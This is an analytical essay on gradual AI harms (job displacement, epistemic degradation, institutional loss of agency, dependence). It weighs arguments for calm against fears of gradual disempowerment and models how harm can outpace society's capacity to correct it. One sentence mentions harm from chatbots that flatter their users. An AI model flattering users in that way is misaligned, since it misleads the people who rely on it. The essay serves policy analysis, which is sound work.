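IRGC observed in its 2018 guidelines that everyone is responsible for part of a complex system, but no one has the legitimacy to act on all of it. This is largely true of gradual AI harms. The table shows who could take responsibility for each harm.

| Harm | Who could measure it | Who could act | What nobody clearly owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic displacement | Statistical agencies | Labour, education and finance ministries | Young people whom firms never hired |
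| Epistemic degradation | Universities and independent survey bodies | Schools, publishers, platforms and election authorities | The overall state of public knowledge |
| Loss of agency in institutions | National auditors | The agency or company that uses the AI, and its regulator | The combined effect of many separate handovers |
| Personal dependence on AI | Health researchers | Developers and consumer regulators | Harm from products that work as advertised |

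Economic displacement is the easiest slow risk to assign, because governments already have employment ministries and have long collected data on it. Although the labour ministry can pay for training, it usually can't set taxes or make firms hire. A single minister could be required to publish a response whenever the gap in young people's employment passed an agreed level. The response might still be bad, but voters would know who was responsible for it.

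Making one ministry responsible for public knowledge would be dangerous, because a government that can decide what counts as degradation can also use that power against its critics. Independent researchers could test how well people spot fakes without having authority over what anyone publishes. Election authorities could keep the narrower job of correcting false information about when and where to vote.

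Loss of human agency is the risk with the least obvious overseer. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some decisions made entirely by machine, but each person has to use it herself, and a hundred successful appeals may not change how the agency works. National auditors are better placed, since they already inspect many agencies and report to parliament rather than to the ministers they inspect. They could plant the errors, publish the results and compare agencies. They usually can't order an agency to change, so parliament would have to decide in advance what happens when staff stop catching mistakes.

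## Whether calm about gradual harm is a bias or a reasonable expectation of adaptation

Someone who is calm about gradual AI harm may be failing to notice a danger, or may reasonably expect people to adapt to it. The difference matters because governments have to pay for audits, baselines and expiring permissions before anyone knows whether they are necessary. If people would have dealt with the harm anyway, that money is wasted.

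### The case for calm

Slow change gives people time to learn from mistakes and correct them. If a bank dismisses 5,000 clerks on one day, they all compete for the same few vacancies. If it dismisses 500 a year for ten years, many will retire or find other work before they lose their jobs, colleges can change their courses, and the government can learn what kind of help works from the early cases.

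In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI. They compare it to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects on the economy and society to take decades, without assuming that AI itself will improve slowly. Inventing a method, building a product with it and persuading people to rely on it are separate steps, and they think each can happen only so fast. Electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

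Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what a person will do, such as commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Buyers have reason to be careful, since one tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old, so they are better evidence of the gap between trying a tool and depending on it than of current use.

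Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move to work that machines don't yet do, including supervising AI. The journalist Derek Thompson, who asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal, accepts their view of the labour market. According to their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he notes that American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5 per cent, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed vulnerable.

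Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to build resilience, as IRGC does. They propose protecting the free press and fair labour markets, hiring technical experts and setting up early-warning systems. If AI is normal, they write, job losses, inequality and a polluted information ecosystem become "far more important" than the catastrophes that dominate the debate. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that resilience matters for diffuse harms too, and that they should have made this clearer. They take gradual harm seriously, and their calm is mainly about whether ordinary politics can cope with it.

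### Alarms that faded

People have also been wrong about new technology many times. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a 1941 study by the paediatrician Mary Preston, who concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had examined were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Americans had owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring in restrictive laws, but delinquency remained a problem. Similar fears followed about television, video games and social media.

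Orben thinks alarm about new technology follows a cycle. People start to worry, and politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists have no general theory from the last alarm, so they start again with the same basic questions. Before they can answer them, attention moves to a newer technology. Many parents who worry about phones today would be glad if their children listened to radio plays, which once caused similar alarm.

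This history supports calm less than it seems to, because Orben also says that people moved on from these worries without evidence settling any of them. They may have learned that radio was harmless, or stopped noticing what it did. The same doubt applies to *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, which found that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Socrates complained that writing would weaken people's memories, and he was probably right. Few people can now recite a long poem, but hardly anyone would give up books to regain that ability.

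Lists of past panics also leave out the warnings that proved correct, because people don't call those panics. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning from petrol would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognized the danger. The United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for ordinary cars until 1996.

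Alarm can be part of how a society adapts. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites research on "privacy panic cycles", in which people feared technologies from portable cameras to drones and later accepted them. But worry about cameras also changed the law. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded to photography and newspaper gossip by proposing a legal right to privacy, and in 1903 New York banned advertisers from using people's pictures without consent. People may have accepted cameras partly because others had worried enough to restrict their use.

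### The price of acting early and of waiting

Early rules can do more damage than the harm they are meant to prevent. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Rules can also lock in the wrong categories. A law that treats all insurance software as high-risk would cover a program that only reads scanned forms as well as one that rejects claims. If a law distinguishes only between "fully automated" decisions and all others, companies have little reason to invent better kinds of partial oversight.

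These are good arguments against restricting a technology because of harms nobody has yet seen, but much weaker ones against measuring those harms or against laws on harms that already exist. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly object to measures that act on predicted harm, restrict people who aren't directly responsible or bypass normal lawmaking. Planting errors in a benefits office's files to see whether staff catch them does none of these. A review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews recent legal scholarship, notes that Kapoor and Narayanan's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

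Waiting can also make harms harder to correct. Orben quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are obvious, so much else depends on it that controlling it is difficult, expensive and slow. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this can happen. They contrast self-driving cars, where a crash quickly damages the company responsible, with social media, where harm is very hard to attribute to a product and regulators have been slow to act. Gradual AI harms are more like those of social media, so the contrast suggests that they will be the slowest to correct.

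Someone also has to build resilience. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes of preparation for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". By May 2026, he and Kapoor were calling the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

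### Who adapts, and to what

The claim that people will adapt may be true of a country over a century, even if most of those whose jobs disappear never recover. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages grew much faster after 1840, but a weaver who was 20 in 1790 would have been 70 by then. Places hit by Chinese imports have likewise stayed poorer for many years.

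People can also adjust their standards instead of their circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster called desires that shrink to fit what is available "adaptive preferences", as when the fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A translator who loses her work to software might say after five years that she never wanted a career. We could test whether she has really changed her mind by asking if she would take the work back on the old terms. If she would do so at once, she has only become resigned to losing it.

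Adaptation makes surveys of satisfaction hard to interpret, though people don't get used to everything. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives and then partly recovered, but on average they did not return to their earlier level, even after finding new work. Anyone who expects unemployed people to recover fully on their own is therefore overestimating how much they usually adapt.

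Finally, some losses are hard to reverse even if people regret them. If a hospital's last doctors who could read scans without AI have retired, nobody there is left to teach the skill.

### When the means of correction wear out

All of these objections leave room for society to correct its mistakes, though slowly and unfairly. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it could, because under gradual disempowerment people lose votes, wages and an informed public, which are their normal means of resisting harmful change.

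They give several examples of how correction could weaken. Societies slowly develop cultural "antibodies" to new dangers, as when people learned to distrust spam emails, but AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them. Firms and individuals may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it. A student who decides against accountancy because she thinks software will do the work makes it more likely that firms will need that software, even if her prediction was premature. People who try to use the state to protect their economic position may find that companies have already used their growing wealth to influence it.

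*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity replaced muscle and candles, but did not compete with the voters and officials who had to regulate it.

### A model of harm and adaptation

A simple model illustrates the disagreement. Suppose each year adds 1 unit of new harm, and society removes 20 per cent of the accumulated harm, *H*. Harm stops growing when society removes it as fast as it arrives, which happens when 0.2*H* = 1, so it settles at 5 units.

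Now suppose that harm also weakens society's ability to remove it:

removal rate = 0.2 × (1 − *H* ÷ *K*)

*K* is the level of harm at and above which the correction rate is zero. A high *K* means that courts, newspapers and employers keep working well even after a lot of damage. Each year society removes an amount of harm equal to *H* times this rate. That amount is greatest when *H* is half of *K*, where it equals *K* ÷ 20. If *K* is 40, society can remove up to 2 units a year, and harm settles at about 5.9, only slightly worse than before. If *K* is 16, society can remove at most 0.8 units a year while 1 unit arrives, so harm grows without limit.

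| Years | Harm with a constant removal rate | Harm with *K* = 40 | Harm with *K* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 13.2 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 31.8 |

After ten years the three societies look much alike. In the society with *K* = 16, the annual increase in harm shrinks for about two decades, from 1 unit in the first year to 0.2 units in year 22. Observers there could reasonably but wrongly think that adaptation was working. The removal rate is a better warning sign. By year 20 it has fallen from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in the society with *K* = 40.

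In the model, a society can also act too late. If the society with *K* = 16 permanently cuts new harm by 30 per cent after 33 years, when *H* is 10.6, harm eventually falls to about 5.2. If it waits another year, until *H* is 10.9, the same cut doesn't stop harm from growing. The point of no return is *H* = 10.8, and nothing noticeable happens when the society crosses it.

Two people could agree on how fast harm is arriving, feel equally frightened or relaxed, and still disagree about *K*. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect believe that *K* is high, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that it is low. Speed also matters, because if harm arrived at 2.1 units a year, even a *K* of 40 would not be enough. The case for calm therefore depends heavily on the claim that AI will spread slowly.

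Real arguments about AI and jobs do seem to depend on this kind of question. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down what guests had said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. On jobs, the optimists' and pessimists' conclusions contradicted each other in only 37 per cent of the pairs compared, against 82 per cent on existential risk. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs. They differed over whether displacement corrects itself without government policy and whether the gains will be concentrated. They also differed over two questions of value, including whether a change that benefits people on average justifies policy action. Better evidence about *K* could settle only part of their dispute. The guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and the paper did not judge whose premises were true.

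Nobody has measured *K* for any of the three AI harms, and the formula may understate how strongly societies respond as harm grows, which would make calm more reasonable. Societies sometimes do more to correct a harm as it gets worse. London's smog of 1952, for example, led to the Clean Air Act four years later. If AI harms provoke a similar reaction, the removal rate would rise with *H*, at least for a while. But the comparison is limited, because the smog killed thousands of people within days and did not make it harder for Parliament to pass a law.

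### When calm is a bias

A person's calm can't be a bias just because other people are more frightened. It is a bias if she does any of the following:

1. She ignores evidence that she could easily have considered.
2. She judges only by recent experience, although the harm could build slowly or have a threshold.
3. She treats two equal harms differently because one of them is sudden.

In the last test, calm is a bias only if someone cares less about slower losses even when the total damage is the same. Ten thousand dismissals in a month usually do more damage than ten thousand over ten years, because they overwhelm the local job market, so it is reasonable to worry more about them. Alarm can fail similar tests, for instance if someone ignores reassuring evidence or bases her view of AI on one frightening week of news.

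**Economic displacement.** Payroll data show no general loss of jobs, so people can doubt that AI has caused mass unemployment without ignoring evidence. But those who assume that displaced workers will soon be fine are ignoring what happened after the China trade shock. Calm based only on this year's low unemployment would fail the second test. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast passes it because it draws on more than a century of earlier technologies, though their critics deny that those are the right comparison. Governments come closest to failing the third test, because they require notice of large layoffs but mostly ignore jobs that employers never advertise, even when as many people lose out.

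**Epistemic degradation.** Calm about AI and elections is fairly well supported so far, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI companions and the damage from chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers. People who are calm because predicted harms failed to appear may be overlooking unpredicted ones like these. Recent experience is an especially bad guide to undetected fakes. Epistemic degradation is also the harm that most obviously fits the model's assumption of a falling removal rate. Corrections work only if people trust whoever issues them, so each loss of trust makes the next false belief harder to correct.

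The evidence on loss of agency is too thin to justify either calm or alarm. People are most likely to fail the second test, because a long run of good drafts doesn't show that staff could still reject a bad one. On the third test, most citizens would resist a general who seized a ministry's powers overnight. They might not object if the ministry handed the same powers to software over 15 years, although they would have no more control over it. They could have good reasons to prefer the software, but the slow pace of the change isn't a good reason to accept it.

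Both sides can cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly using a program that scored applicants for risk. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament exposed the injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. Dutch institutions corrected the error, but only after many families had fallen deep into debt. The correction also depended on people who could still read the files and understand what had gone wrong.

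### What should change people's minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say they have joined efforts to agree on indicators that could decide between their view and the expectation of imminent superintelligence. The dispute over gradual harm needs its own indicators. The model suggests they should measure how well society corrects harm, because the amount of harm may look similar for years whichever side is right.

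| Harm | Should worry people who are calm | Should reassure people who are worried |
|---|---|---|
| Economic displacement | Each new group of displaced workers takes longer than the last to regain its former pay | Young people shut out of exposed jobs catch up with earlier cohorts within a few years |
| Epistemic degradation | Corrections change fewer minds each year, and people reject more real recordings | People keep telling real recordings from fake ones as the fakes improve |
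| Loss of agency | Staff miss more planted errors, and agencies can't withdraw software that fails | Staff keep catching errors, and agencies replace failed software without long disruption |

One bad year should not change anyone's mind, because all of these measures will fluctuate. Both sides should say in advance how large a shift would count as evidence, and over how many years. Otherwise people who are calm can always say that adaptation takes time, and people who are worried can always say that the collapse has not come yet.

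Evidence that people are content should count for less than evidence of what they can still do. Suppose in 2040 most citizens say they are happy to let software decide their benefit claims. They may have found that it decides well, or they may no longer be able to imagine an official doing it. If the agency switched the software off for a month in one district and its staff could handle the claims, citizens would at least have a real alternative to compare with the software.
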